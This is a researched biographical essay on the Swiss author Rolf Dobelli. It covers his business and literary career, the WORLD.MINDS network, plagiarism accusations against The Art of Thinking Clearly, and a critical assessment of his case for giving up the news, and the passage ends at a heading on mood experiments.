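# Rolf Dobelli: career, books and the case against fear of AI

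## From St. Gallen to getAbstract, novels and WORLD.MINDS

Rolf Dobelli (born 15 July 1966 in Lucerne) is a Swiss author and entrepreneur. He is best known for *The Art of Thinking Clearly*, a book of short chapters on cognitive biases, which are systematic mistakes in reasoning. It became a bestseller in German after it appeared in 2011, and in English two years later. He has also argued for giving up the news, and in 2015 he wrote that self-aware AI will not arrive within a thousand years. He made that prediction on Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman put one question a year to scientists and writers. By 2015 he had also managed in an airline group, co-founded a company that sells book summaries, and written novels. In 2008 he founded WORLD.MINDS, an invitation-only community of people from science, business and culture.

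Much of the published information about Dobelli's career originally comes from him. Speakers' agencies, bookshops and conference pages repeat the same few paragraphs, often word for word. The dates are mostly accurate, though the superlatives call for more caution.

### Studies and Swissair

Dobelli studied philosophy and business administration at the University of St. Gallen. He received his first degree in 1991 and his doctorate in 1995, according to *Rolf Dobelli*, a profile on the French-language financial site Zonebourse. His own website describes the two as an MBA and a PhD in philosophy. His thesis dealt with the "deconstruction" of economic discourse. In deconstruction, a way of reading associated with the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, the critic looks for a text's unstated assumptions and for places where its own terms undermine its argument. The title suggests a study of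 how economists write and argue, more than a work of economics.

He then took finance and management posts in subsidiaries of Swissair, then the national airline. Zonebourse lists him as chief financial officer of Nuance Australia in 1996 and chief executive of Nuance-Watson, a travel retailer in Hong Kong, in 1998. These are presumably the Swissair jobs, since they fall between his doctorate and his first company. They also fit the periods in Australia and Hong Kong that the speakers' agency Leading Minds mentions. Another agency, London Speaker Bureau Asia, says he was chief executive of "several" Swissair subsidiaries, but the Zonebourse profile clearly supports only one such post. The profile also lists him as former president of Nuance, Inc., a voice-technology firm in Martinsville, Indiana, probably because it confuses two companies with the same name.

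### getAbstract

In 1999 Dobelli, Thomas Bergen and Patrick Brigger founded getAbstract, a company based in Lucerne that summarizes business books and has since added articles and videos. Business journalists write the summaries, which come out in seven languages, including Chinese and Russian. Zonebourse also describes getAbstract as a rating service, so customers get an assessment of the material with each summary.

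Businesses pay for getAbstract's summaries. The company partners with more than 500 publishers but is owned by its own management. Both sides presumably gain from the partnerships, because selling condensed versions of copyrighted books is safer with the publishers' consent, and a good summary may lead to a few sales of the original.

The company's size is harder to establish. Dobelli's biography on Edge calls getAbstract the world's largest publisher of "compressed business knowledge". London Speaker Bureau Asia uses the same phrase and Leading Minds has a German version of it, which suggests that all three drew on one promotional text. Dobelli was chairman from 2009 to 2011, according to Zonebourse, and resigned in 2011 to concentrate on writing. Bergen and Brigger stayed on as chief executive and chairman.

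During his getAbstract years, Dobelli also presented a weekly television programme, but accounts of it differ. According to his website, he hosted a show about books and business on Bloomberg Television Germany from 2003 until 2008. According to another account, he hosted *Seitenweise Wirtschaft* (roughly, "Business by the Page") from 2001 to 2009 for the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), the Zurich newspaper and media company. The title suggests a similar programme, so one company may have produced what the other broadcast, but that would not explain the different dates.

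### The novels

By the time he left getAbstract, Dobelli had been publishing fiction for eight years. The Zurich house Diogenes published his first novel, *Fünfunddreissig* ("Thirty-five"), in 2003. He followed it in 2004 with *Und was machen Sie beruflich?* ("And What Is Your Job?"), in 2006 with *Himmelreich* ("Kingdom of Heaven"), in 2007 with *Turbulenzen* ("Turbulence") and *Wer bin ich?* ("Who Am I?"), and in 2010 with *Massimo Marini*. According to an author biography on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, their themes are the search for meaning at work, the meaning of success and the role of randomness in life. The first, subtitled "A Midlife Story", already shows his growing discontent with a life spent purely in business. It became a bestseller and was translated into several languages, according to the same biography.

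*Massimo Marini* brings the themes of success and chance together in a single day. According to the plot summary on the Swiss online shop Galaxus, the hero reaches the peak of his career on 17 October 2007, when the builders of the Gotthard Base Tunnel, the world's longest, celebrate their first major breakthrough. He is ruined the same day. The blurb describes the 379-page book as both a social novel and a novel of development. Galaxus lists the paperback in a fifth edition, so the book kept selling for some years. Its critical reception is harder to gauge, because Dobelli's website says critics and readers praise "a new voice in German fiction" and an author with a rare understanding of the business world, but does not name the critics.

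It is also unclear how many novels Dobelli has written. The website gives the number as seven, all from Diogenes, which is almost certainly too high. Helena Vieira, the managing editor of LSE Business Review, a blog of the London School of Economics, credited him with six books of fiction when she interviewed him in 2017. Diogenes had published six of his titles by 2010, but not all of them are novels. *Wer bin ich?* is a set of 777 indiscreet questions to the reader, and another may be a collection of aphorisms, since the PaperBackSwap biography mentions those too. The seventh title would be *Fragen an das Leben* ("Questions to Life", 2014), which from its title is probably another book of questions. Dobelli has continued to use the question form in *Jetzt sind Sie gefragt* ("Now It's Your Turn", 2025) and *Das können nur Sie beantworten* ("Only You Can Answer That", 2026).

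Dobelli explored chance in his professional work as well as his fiction. A 2009 French edition of *Fooled by Randomness*, by the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, included a conversation between Taleb and Dobelli. Taleb also spoke at the community Dobelli had started in 2008.

### WORLD.MINDS

According to WORLD.MINDS, the community began in 2008, when Dobelli rented a bar in Zurich, invited twenty scientists and twenty chief executives, and asked the scientists to present their most breathtaking results. He meant to do it only once. Swissinfo, the international service of Swiss public broadcasting, puts the first gathering at 30 people, not 40, in *An 'ideas salon' for the 21st century*, its report from a 2018 event. The meetings were called ZURICH.MINDS until 2016, when the foundation behind them became WORLD.MINDS.

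The WORLD.MINDS website tells everyone except international scholars not to write in about joining, saying "We will contact you," according to The Daily Beast, as cited by Valuetainment, an American media company. WORLD.MINDS says its charter allows no more than 500 business members worldwide and requires that scientists make up at least 51% of the membership, to keep the community from turning into a business club. It puts total membership at 1,500, which means at least 765 scientists. If there are 500 business members, at most 235 places remain for artists, politicians and everyone else. Business members and wealthy individuals fund the community.

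The Swissinfo report is the fullest outside description of a WORLD.MINDS event. About 400 guests came to the Kaufleuten theatre in Zurich on 9 May 2018 for a day on mobility. Dobelli was master of ceremonies, and fifteen speakers had ten minutes each. A former marine presented a jet suit, which the venue would not let him fly. A Stanford aeronautics researcher described a plan to use laser beams to send a one-inch satellite beyond the solar system. Students from ETH Zurich, the federal technical university, showed a vehicle meant to carry passengers between cities through tunnels at very high speed. Half-hour breaks gave guests time to trade business cards, and ties were forbidden. The speakers received Breitling watches, and the hosts thanked a long list of corporate sponsors.

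Swissinfo's reporter liked the energy but observed that the future looked bright as long as attention stayed on the technologies and away from their misuse. Kipper Blakeley, who put the programme together, said she had wanted the speakers to give the audience a wake-up call. The main symposium each winter has a wider range of speakers, including philosophers and social thinkers who raise the possible harms of progress. Blakeley also said that WORLD.MINDS differs from TED, the American conference series that became famous for its online videos, because the Zurich events are meant for the people in the room.

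The formats have since grown to include luncheons, soirées, fireside chats, city symposia and video calls under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Speakers have included the former German chancellor Gerhard Schröder, the former South African president F. W. de Klerk, the architect Norman Foster and the artist Ai Weiwei, who appeared in 2017 in conversation with the collector Uli Sigg. The NZZ described WORLD.MINDS as a salon for the 21st century, and Noah Kirsch of The Daily Beast called it a secretive "Mini Davos", after the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum meets. WORLD.MINDS itself prints a friendlier comparison, "a thinking man's Davos", in a testimonial from Matt Kaminski, a former editor-in-chief of POLITICO who sits on its advisory board.

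### Axel Springer and the POLITICO interviews

WORLD.MINDS consists of a non-profit foundation and a company that organises the events. In March 2022 the German media group Axel Springer bought a majority of the events company. FIPP's *Axel Springer acquires majority stake in WORLD.MINDS*, which reads like the buyer's press release, presents the deal as a step in building up Springer's conference and community business. Christoph Keese, who ran Axel Springer's consulting arm, had already joined Dobelli as co-managing director on 1 February, and a Springer executive, Peter Würtenberger, joined the company's board. The foundation, which pays for scientists to take part in events and spread their findings, was not part of the sale and remained under its own board.

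The separation between the two sides is open to question. Flashes & Flames' *Axel Springer buys World.Minds* (2022), a short item in the media trade press, pointed out that Ralph Büchi, chair of Springer's supervisory board, was also a trustee of WORLD.MINDS. Büchi now sits on the foundation's board and is executive chairman in the team that runs the community. The foundation is legally independent, but Büchi, with his long career at Springer, holds senior positions on both sides.

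WORLD.MINDS then expanded abroad. At a geopolitics forum in Berlin, where the speakers included former CIA director David Petraeus, Dobelli said the partnership let the community go "far beyond the Swiss borders", according to FIPP's *Leading global security voices convene for discussions*. By 2026 WORLD.MINDS had a chief executive, Corinna Hoyer, and a director for the Middle East. It announced its annual symposium for Zurich on 11 and 12 March, and in September it held a salon in Madrid. According to the website, the WORLD.MINDS team and Axel Springer jointly own the events company, but their shares are not given. Dobelli is listed there as founder, and on the invitation pages as "Founder & Curator", so he seems to have handed over daily management but stayed involved in the programme.

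Through the network, he has also begun a second career as an interviewer. In October 2023 POLITICO published his conversation with the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert about the war in Israel and the two-state solution. On 2 December 2023, days after the death of the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, it published Dobelli's interview with him under a headline that called it "maybe" Kissinger's last. Kissinger wanted to drop the two-state solution, which Olmert had defended. An interview with an Israeli military figure about the future of the Middle East followed in December 2024.

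Axel Springer also owns POLITICO, according to Fortune (2024). Olmert had spoken at WORLD.MINDS, and Kissinger sat on its advisory board until he died. Dobelli was therefore interviewing people from his own circle for a publication whose owner had bought into WORLD.MINDS. This probably explains part of his access, though it does not make the answers less newsworthy. Dobelli had already interviewed Kissinger for the NZZ in May 2021, before the Springer deal.

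### The thread Dobelli sees

For *Rolf Dobelli*, Helena Vieira (2017) questioned Dobelli by email in October 2017, before he gave a talk at the London School of Economics. She asked how being a writer who also ran an international community fit the advice in his new book, *The Art of the Good Life*. The book recommended focus and staying within one's "circle of competence", the area in which a person has real skill. Dobelli answered that a bundle of very specific skills, rather than a job title, defines the circle. His own skill, he said, was expressing concepts "in a clear and concise way", as he had done at getAbstract and was doing in his books, and as scientists did on stage at WORLD.MINDS. The thousands of non-fiction books he had read for getAbstract had helped him write his own.

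The account fits the summaries and the ten-minute talks well but fits the novels poorly, and Dobelli left both the novels and the airline years out of his answer. He was also looking back over two decades and choosing which parts to connect.

The book offers 52 "mental tools", a term Dobelli adapted from the "mental models" of the American investor Charlie Munger, and he compares the set to a Swiss army knife. In the interview, Vieira pointed out that two of the tools conflict. In one chapter Dobelli tells readers to ask a friend what is going on inside their own heads, and in another he says that other people's opinions matter far less than they think. Dobelli replied that the views of a spouse or a good friend count, because introspection is unreliable and changes with the mood of the day, but that those of the wider public are "white noise". He also argued that people lose their advantages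 by competing for the same qualifications, and he advised investing in a niche instead of something mainstream such as an MBA, a degree he holds himself.

The philosopher Nigel Warburton took a similar view of Dobelli's skill. In an interview on critical thinking, quoted on Five Books' *Books by Rolf Dobelli* page, he recommended *The Art of Thinking Clearly*, calling the book unpretentious and praising its author as "a summariser of other people's thoughts".

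## The Art of Thinking Clearly and the dispute over its sources

Dobelli's skill at summarizing made *The Art of Thinking Clearly* an international bestseller. But in 2013, three writers objected that he had used their work without proper credit.

### From newspaper column to bestseller

The book began as a private list of common thinking errors. In *Hays-Forum Basel 2016*, his summary of a talk at a business event, Dobelli (2016) recalled that he started the list so as not to gamble away the money he had earned, and that he did not intend to publish it. He later turned it into a weekly column for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), and newspapers in Switzerland and the Netherlands also carried his columns. In 2011 the publisher Hanser collected 52 of the texts as *Die Kunst des klaren Denkens*. Tepe and Tepe (2021), in *Denkfehler* ("Thinking Errors"), an essay on Dobelli and the philosophy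 of prejudice, describe the format as three pages on each error plus an illustration. A second volume, *Die Kunst des klugen Handelns*, followed in 2012. The English edition of 2013 draws on both volumes and has 99 short chapters.

A typical chapter names an error, illustrates it with a story or an experiment and ends with advice. In the chapter on the "swimmer's body illusion", for example, Dobelli writes that professional swimmers became good swimmers because they had the right build, and that their physique does not come from training. He applies the same reasoning to Harvard, which he says may be a terrible school that simply recruits the brightest students. Farnam Street's *The Art of Thinking Clearly*, a blog post recommending the book, includes excerpts in which he credits Taleb with the name of the illusion.

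The German book entered *Der Spiegel*'s bestseller list at number one and spent 80 consecutive weeks in the top ten. According to the magazine, it was the best-selling non-fiction book of 2012 in Germany and Switzerland. In *Swiss Jonah Lehrer*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the American psychologist Christopher Chabris said the book had sold more than a million copies worldwide by September 2013. Chabris was complaining about the book and probably took the figure from its publicity. Atlantic Books, which publishes Dobelli in Britain, now puts sales at more than three million copies in over 50 languages.

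### Knowing what to avoid

Dobelli calls thinking errors systematic because they tend to go in one direction. For example, people overestimate their knowledge far more often than they underestimate it, so the errors do not cancel out.

In the epilogue, Dobelli argues that nobody can say for certain what brings success or happiness, but we do know what destroys them. He concludes that knowing what not to do is more powerful than knowing what to do, and that a person who gets rid of the errors on the list can trust the upside to "take care of itself". He calls this approach the via negativa, or negative path, a theological term for describing God only by what God is not. He illustrates it with Michelangelo, who supposedly told the pope that he had made his David by removing everything that was not David.

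There is a good case for this view, because successful people do many things and their success does not show which of them helped, while one serious mistake, such as borrowing too much, can ruin an otherwise well-run business. But identifying a harmful habit takes the same kind of evidence as identifying a helpful one. If most bankrupt founders were overconfident, that proves little until someone checks how many prosperous founders were overconfident too. Avoiding ruin is also not the same as doing well. Dobelli himself made this point in *Conversation with Rolf Dobelli*, his exchange with Taleb from 2007 to 2009, where he wrote that "happiness is not equal to the absence of disaster".

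### The forecaster who is always right

One of the book's best examples needs only simple arithmetic. A swindler emails 50,000 people a prediction that the stock market will rise next month, and another 50,000 a prediction that it will fall. Whichever way the market moves, half of them have received a correct forecast. He drops the others, divides the remaining 50,000 into two groups and again sends them opposite predictions. The list shrinks to 25,000 people after the second month, 12,500 after the third and 3,125 after the fifth. After ten months it has halved ten times:

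100,000 ÷ 2^10 = 100,000 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 98

Each of these 98 people has received ten correct forecasts in a row, so some will trust the sender with their money. Dobelli suggests that the sender take it and start a new life in Brazil.

The sender knows nothing about the market. A recipient who thinks there was only one series of forecasts will calculate that a guesser had a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, and conclude that the sender has skill. But the sender predicted both outcomes every month, so about 98 people were bound to receive ten correct forecasts. Those 98 people cannot see the other 99,902, who all got a wrong forecast at some point. Survivorship bias is the error of judging by the cases that survived a selection while overlooking those that dropped out.

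Dobelli tells this story in his chapter on induction, inferring a general rule from past cases. His chapter on survivorship bias uses writers instead. He says that for every successful author there are 100 whose books do not sell, and for each of those another 100 who never found a publisher. By these figures, which are only illustrative, about one writer in 10,000 succeeds. He advises readers to visit the graves of once-promising projects, investments and careers as often as they can.

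In practice, this means asking how many people started. If 1,000 fund managers each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about one of them would beat it ten years in a row by luck alone. One such streak among 1,000 managers is therefore no evidence of skill, though twenty would be hard to explain by luck.

### Whether learning about errors helps

Dobelli wrote in 2016 that thinking errors are too deeply ingrained for people to erase, but that labels and vivid examples can improve the quality of decisions. His evidence was his own experience. Once he had his list of thinking errors, he felt calmer and noticed his mistakes sooner. He goes through the list item by item for important decisions, as a pilot uses a checklist.

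Psychologists have tested the general claim. Early attempts to train people out of biases had little success, but in 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues published two experiments with better results. In a single session, participants either watched an instructional video or played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The training covered six biases, three in each experiment, including confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs) and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number one hears). The games reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times.

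Participants in these studies knew they were being tested. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge examined whether training also helped people who did not know. They gave 290 graduate students a training game of the same kind and an apparently unrelated business case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Because of their course timetables, some students did the training before the case and others after it. Those who had already trained were less likely to choose the inferior option, the one that fitted the case's initial hypothesis. The result is encouraging, but the study tested only one decision and one bias.

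Hans Korteling, Jasmin Gerritsma and Alexander Toet were more cautious in a 2021 review. They found only twelve adequate studies that had followed participants for at least two weeks, and only one that had tested whether the benefit carried over to different tasks and contexts. Most of the training effects lasted, but the reviewers concluded there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

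None of this work tested a book, but Dobelli's chapters most resemble the videos, which also defined biases, gave examples and offered advice. A modest benefit is therefore plausible for a reader who concentrates on a few errors, though less likely for one who reads 99 chapters in a row and never practises. Tepe and Tepe doubt that anyone could effectively apply advice on even the 52 errors in the German edition, and propose grouping them under a few general tendencies, such as misjudging probabilities or causes. They also think Dobelli overrates the chances of lasting correction, because many errors are comforting. For instance, a person who goes on believing an authority avoids a quarrel. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it might explain why people often keep making errors they know about.

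### The accusations of 2013

Taleb was a friend as well as a source. According to SuperSummary's *The Art Of Thinking Clearly*, a commercial study guide, Dobelli says in the book's introduction that a chance meeting with Taleb awakened his interest in thinking errors. Dobelli mentioned in their published conversation that he had also followed the drafts of Taleb's *The Black Swan*. Taleb introduced Dobelli to his literary agent and endorsed him. In the endorsement, which still appears in epravo.cz's Czech e-book listing, *Pasti v myšlení a jak do nich nespadnout*, Taleb credits Dobelli with a combination of knowledge and imagination that has been very rare since the Renaissance.

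Taleb withdrew that praise in *Rolf Dobelli's Serial Plagiarism of N. N. Taleb's Incerto* (2013), published on his website, Fooled by Randomness. The *Incerto* is his series of books on uncertainty. He set some thirty passages from his own writing and lectures beside similar ones by Dobelli, and also claimed that Dobelli's case against the news originated with him. His most serious charge concerned *Antifragile* (2012). Taleb said he had entrusted Dobelli with the unpublished manuscript, and that Dobelli had summarised its section on via negativa in the German weekly *Die Zeit* without attribution before the book appeared. He wrote that the breach of trust upset him more than the copying. He explained that he had never read Dobelli's German books and had expected a novelist's view of thinking errors. He also resigned from ZURICH.MINDS.

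Chabris and his co-author Daniel Simons, also a psychologist, made a narrower complaint, listing five passages that Dobelli had copied or closely paraphrased from their book *The Invisible Gorilla* (2010) without attribution. The title of the *Swiss Jonah Lehrer* post compared Dobelli to Lehrer, an American science writer who had lost his reputation in 2012 for recycling and inventing material.

Dobelli answered with a page of corrections on his website and took sole responsibility there for all errors and omissions. The page lists eleven changes for the second edition, five concerning Chabris and Simons and six concerning Taleb. One of the six was not on Taleb's list. Dobelli did not address the charge about via negativa on the page.

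Claudius Seidl, a culture editor at the FAZ, defended Dobelli in that newspaper. Seidl wrote that not one sentence suggested Dobelli had thought it all up himself, and that the constant references to academic authorities were almost tiresome. The FAZ had published Dobelli's column, so it was not neutral. According to Taleb, Hanser attributed the attack to envy. Taleb called this "lunacy" because the book had gone unnoticed in the United States.

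The dispute may have been settled out of court. An information box in *Das Dilemma des «Seelendiebstahls»* ("The Dilemma of 'Soul Theft'"), a Swiss newspaper interview about another plagiarism case, reports a settlement and a reprint by Hanser with source references. The box includes no confirmation from Taleb, Dobelli or Hanser.

### Quotation marks, credit and ideas

The accusations cover several kinds of borrowing, and the evidence is clearest for missing quotation marks, because Dobelli admitted omitting them. Chabris and Simons had described a cinnamon bun whose "twisty rolls eerily resembled" Mother Teresa's face. In Dobelli's version its "markings resembled" her, and the rest of the description is almost identical. He conceded that he had "used and slightly paraphrased" the passage without quoting it. Four of the five passages were in his endnotes, where fewer readers would see them,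 but the fifth opened a chapter.

The corrections were also careless. For a passage about talking to passengers while driving, Dobelli added a reference to pages 353–354 of *The Invisible Gorilla*. Those are the page numbers of his own version of the passage; the original is on page 26. The same mistake appears in the British edition's source notes, Gollancz's *A Note on Sources*, in a file dated 23 October 2013.

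Missing credit is more serious, and the best example is a story about a restaurant bill. In *Fooled by Randomness*, Taleb tosses a coin with a trader at a New York restaurant, loses and pays. The trader tells him, "Considering the alternative paths, you've actually already paid for half of this dinner." In Dobelli's book, an American friend visiting Switzerland loses the toss and makes the same remark to Dobelli, word for word. Dobelli acknowledged that the idea was Taleb's and said he remembered Taleb telling this exact story at a dinner in Switzerland. But he had presented it to readers as something that had recently happened to him, and a footnote alone would not have corrected that.

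The forecasting trick was also on Taleb's list. His version in *Fooled by Randomness* uses letters and 10,000 names from a phone book. Dobelli changed the medium and the numbers and wrote his own sentences, but he did not credit Taleb. He agreed to name Taleb in the text, and explained that he had needed 100,000 addresses because five correct forecasts in a row would not bring in millions. The mathematician John Allen Paulos had described a version in *Innumeracy* in 1988, before either book, but Dobelli took the trick from Taleb and should have said so from the start.

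British readers had less chance to see where the material came from. By Taleb's count, Dobelli cited him 23 times in the American endnotes and about a dozen times in the text, but the British edition, which Taleb says accounted for most of the English sales, had no notes section. This makes Seidl's defence weaker for the British edition.

Claims about borrowed ideas are the hardest to judge, because many of the ideas did not begin with Taleb either. For example, Dobelli's story of a million monkeys speculating on the stock market resembles one in a Taleb lecture, but the British notes trace it to Burton Malkiel's *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* (1973). Some of Taleb's other examples are weak. One is a saying about barbers that he credits to the investor Warren Buffett, and another is little more than the phrase "hot air".

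Taleb conceded that many of the passages might not count as plagiarism on their own, but argued that the probabilities compound, making an innocent explanation less likely with every match. This argument works only if the matches are independent. Dobelli makes the same point in his notes about a story in which all fifteen members of a group were late for a rehearsal on the day their church exploded. If each independently had a 5% chance of being late, the chance of all fifteen being late would be about 3 in 100 billion billion, but he thinks their lateness was correlated. Two writers who read the same investors and psychologists will also overlap more often than by chance. Dobelli openly used Taleb's books, so the number of matches matters less than whether he credited each one.

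The via negativa charge remains the hardest for Dobelli to answer. In his British notes, he credits the idea only to Charlie Munger, who liked to say that he wanted to know where he was going to die so that he would never go there. Dobelli cites that remark from a 2006 book, so well before *Antifragile* he could have learned from Munger to look first at what to avoid. But the Munger quotations do not account for the theological term or for Michelangelo's David, which Dobelli and Taleb both use together to make the same argument. Taleb did share drafts with Dobelli, who credits one example in the notes to an "early manuscript of *The Black Swan*". Dobelli therefore quite likely drew on the *Antifragile* manuscript as well, though only Taleb has described how Dobelli came to have it.

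Philipp Theisohn, the literary scholar interviewed in *Das Dilemma des «Seelendiebstahls»*, says that authors who find a few copied sentences often come to believe that everything in the other book is theirs. He adds that lists of snippets give a distorted picture unless someone compares the whole texts. This is a reason not to treat every item on Taleb's list as equally damaging, though it does not excuse the restaurant story.

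### The later advice books

Dobelli continued to write in short chapters. *The Art of the Good Life* (2017) moved from thinking errors to tools for living. He told LSE Business Review that several of these tools also apply to organisations, above all modesty, because modest employees and managers produce less "bullshit". His book on giving up the news came out in German in 2019 and in English in 2020.

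*The Not-To-Do List*, which appeared in German in 2024 and in English a year later, applies the via negativa to everyday life. Its chapters recommend being unreliable, drifting through the day, ruining one's marriage and practising ingratitude, and readers are supposed to do the opposite. The Week's *The key to living well is so much simpler than you think* (2025) reports that Dobelli openly credits the method to a graduation speech by Munger on how to guarantee a life of misery. Dobelli writes that the causes of success are hard to identify, but that "we know for sure what makes it an impossibility", a thesis that has hardly changed since 2011.

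The book also contains more conventional advice. Dobelli compares willpower to a muscle that grows with training and helps readers overcome their "inner pigdog", a literal translation of the German expression for one's lazy side. However, a 2016 replication study in 23 laboratories found almost no support for the related claim that willpower, like a muscle, tires with use.

Since then he has published another English title, *Success Through Less* (2025), and the two German question books of 2025 and 2026.

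## The argument for giving up the news

Dobelli applied the via negativa to information before he published a book on thinking errors. In August 2010 he posted a manifesto, *Avoid News*, on his website, telling people to stop following the news altogether. *Avoid News* (Dobelli, 2010) gives fifteen reasons and a thirty-day plan. Dobelli wrote in it that a year without news had brought him less anxiety and more time.

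The argument reached a larger audience in April 2013, when Dobelli visited the Guardian in London to promote *The Art of Thinking Clearly*. He told a room full of its journalists that their work was "basically entertainment", according to The Irish Times' *Journalism has become 'ridiculous'*. The Guardian then published a shorter version of the essay, with ten reasons to give up the news. The German book, *Die Kunst des digitalen Lebens*, followed in 2019, and the English one, *Stop Reading the News*, in 2020. Dobelli told The Irish Times that he regretted waiting so long, because by then he had "strange allies" such as Donald Trump.

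### The debt to Taleb

In the introduction to *Avoid News*, Dobelli called Taleb one of the first to see news consumption as a serious problem and credited him with many of the insights that followed. During the wider plagiarism dispute of 2013, Taleb wrote on Fooled by Randomness that this credit had later disappeared, and that the Guardian version cited him only on a minor point.

Taleb was right about the Guardian, which credited him with one example but left out the general acknowledgement. A copy of the original essay that mentions the publication of *The Art of Thinking Clearly* in spring 2013 still includes the acknowledgement, so Dobelli had not removed it from his own website before then. But the newspaper's much larger readership never saw it. Dobelli's 2020 essay for the news site The Correspondent repeats the line that news is to the mind what sugar is to the body, a comparison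 Taleb claims as his own, and does not mention Taleb.

Taleb exaggerated when he said that the idea was "not found elsewhere". Henry David Thoreau wrote in *Walden* (1854) that he had never read any memorable news in a newspaper. But Dobelli's version clearly owes a lot to Taleb. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *The Fooled by Randomness Effect and the Internet Diet*, Taleb recalls going on a "news diet" when he became a trader, and Dobelli's essay is subtitled "Towards a Healthy News Diet".

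### What Dobelli means by news

In The Correspondent's *Hello, my name is Rolf, and I’m a newsaholic*, Dobelli defines news as "information on events from across the world", such as a bus accident in Australia or the closing price of the Dow Jones. He calls long articles, documentaries and books the opposite of news, because they can explain events. He still avoids long articles in newspapers, because short items surround them, and he has given up radio and television. He says he makes an exception for four magazines, The New Yorker, Foreign Affairs, Science and Nature. He also allows Google searches, and suggests a weekly glance at The Economist's summary page for people who fear missing something.

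These exceptions make the advice milder than it sounds. Foreign Affairs covers wars and elections, and Science and Nature have news sections. Dobelli objects mainly to short, frequent reports that people did not ask for, and much less to current events as a subject.

### Risk and relevance

Dobelli says that news gives people a false picture of risk because editors prefer vivid events to slow developments. He says people therefore worry too much about terrorism and plane crashes and too little about chronic stress and resistance to antibiotics. The psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found good evidence for part of this in 1979, when they compared the coverage in two American newspapers with mortality statistics. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. People's estimates of how often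 each cause killed tended to follow the coverage. This does not prove that newspapers caused the mistakes, since editors and readers may find the same deaths striking. Combs and Slovic also did not test whether people who avoid news judge risks better, which Dobelli's advice assumes.

His main example is a bridge that collapses under a car. He says reporters cover the driver, when the important question is whether other bridges might fall. Philadelphia Magazine's *The Guardian Is Wrong* answered with a real case. After a bridge collapse in Minneapolis killed 13 people in 2007, journalists told the survivors' stories but also reported on weak infrastructure around the country. Requests for national bridge data in the first 24 hours reportedly exceeded those on any day in the previous 20 years.

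Dobelli also considers news irrelevant to people's lives. He challenges readers to name one story, out of about 10,000 they have read in the past year, that helped them make a better decision about a serious matter. The economist Bryan Caplan, who also thinks news is mostly a waste of time, praised this passage in a 2011 post on Econlib, but he found a few of Dobelli's other arguments silly and a larger number poorly documented.

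Caplan's readers nevertheless gave examples. One had heard about a change in US payroll tax in time to pay the right amount. Another, who worked in finance, had combined reports of flat house prices in 2007 with earlier reports of credit card defaults, and saw the mortgage crisis coming sooner than many colleagues. Dobelli had asked for only one example, so these answer him even though people remember their successes better than their failures.

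His stronger argument is that readers have to get through a lot of trivia to find each useful item, because nobody knows what a story is worth before reading it. Headlines reduce how much they have to read, though. One of Caplan's readers skimmed them and opened perhaps one story in 200.

Dobelli's historical examples are less reliable. He writes that no news organization treated the 1914 assassination in Sarajevo as more than another political murder, but The New York Times put it on the front page the next day. He also dates the first internet browser to 1995, about five years too late.

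The pandemic showed how quickly the relevance of news can change. *Understanding the Digital News Consumption Experience During the COVID Pandemic* (2022) studied 22 people's news habits. All of them had first followed the news more closely to learn about the virus and how to avoid it, and then set limits. Sixteen spent less time on news in the second week of the study than in the first. The sample is small, but these people needed the news for a while and then needed less of it, which is a reason to cut back rather than quit.

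### Attention, stress and passivity

Dobelli argues that news interrupts concentration and trains the brain to skim, until most news readers can no longer get through a long article. The claim about interruption is plausible, especially for phone alerts. He told The Irish Times that news "that gets pushed to you" is the worst kind and that print is much better.

His evidence for lasting damage is weak. He says a 2001 Canadian study showed that comprehension falls as the number of hyperlinks rises, but his footnote cites a Wired article by the technology writer Nicholas Carr. Dobelli seems to have merged two studies that Carr describes. In the Canadian one, people read a short story, and those who had to click on links to continue took longer and found it more confusing. A different researcher varied the number of links. Both studies tested the effects of links, and neither shows that following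 the news reduces anyone's ability to read.

Dobelli also tries to measure the time that news wastes. He assumes that a billion people each spent an hour following the 2008 terrorist attacks in Mumbai. That comes to more than 100,000 years, or "nearly 2,000 lives" at an average life expectancy of 66, far more than the 200 or so people the terrorists killed. The figure is closer to 1,700 lives. More seriously, he treats an hour of attention as an hour of death, a method that would also count many lives lost to watching a football World Cup final.

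Dobelli writes that alarming stories repeatedly trigger the release of cortisol, a stress hormone, and so harm digestion and immunity. In 2012 Marie-France Marin and colleagues had men and women read either negative or neutral newspaper extracts. The negative news alone did not raise cortisol. Women who had read it reacted more strongly to a stressful task afterwards, but men did not. This gives Dobelli's claim some support, but a stronger reaction to one task is very different from chronic stress. Distress may also increase news reading, as *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026) cites research suggesting that distressed people may turn to the news more, which can make them feel worse.

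Many people do find the news unpleasant. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2025 found that 40% of people across the countries it surveyed sometimes or often avoided the news. *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* (Singh, 2026) lists the main reasons as its effect on mood (39%), the amount of it (31%) and too much coverage of war (30%). These are probably percentages of the avoiders rather than of everyone surveyed, since otherwise almost all the avoiders would have mentioned mood.

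Dobelli argues that news makes people passive because most of it concerns things they cannot change. He thinks this produces learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because their actions seem to make no difference. He admits that it is "a bit of a stretch" to link this to depression. If news made people passive, more newspapers should make citizens less active. But in 2011 the economists Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson reported that one additional paper raised voter turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, based on openings and closures of American daily newspapers from 1869 to 2004. The effect is small, and a local daily is very different from a stream of phone alerts.

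### Experiments on mood and knowledge

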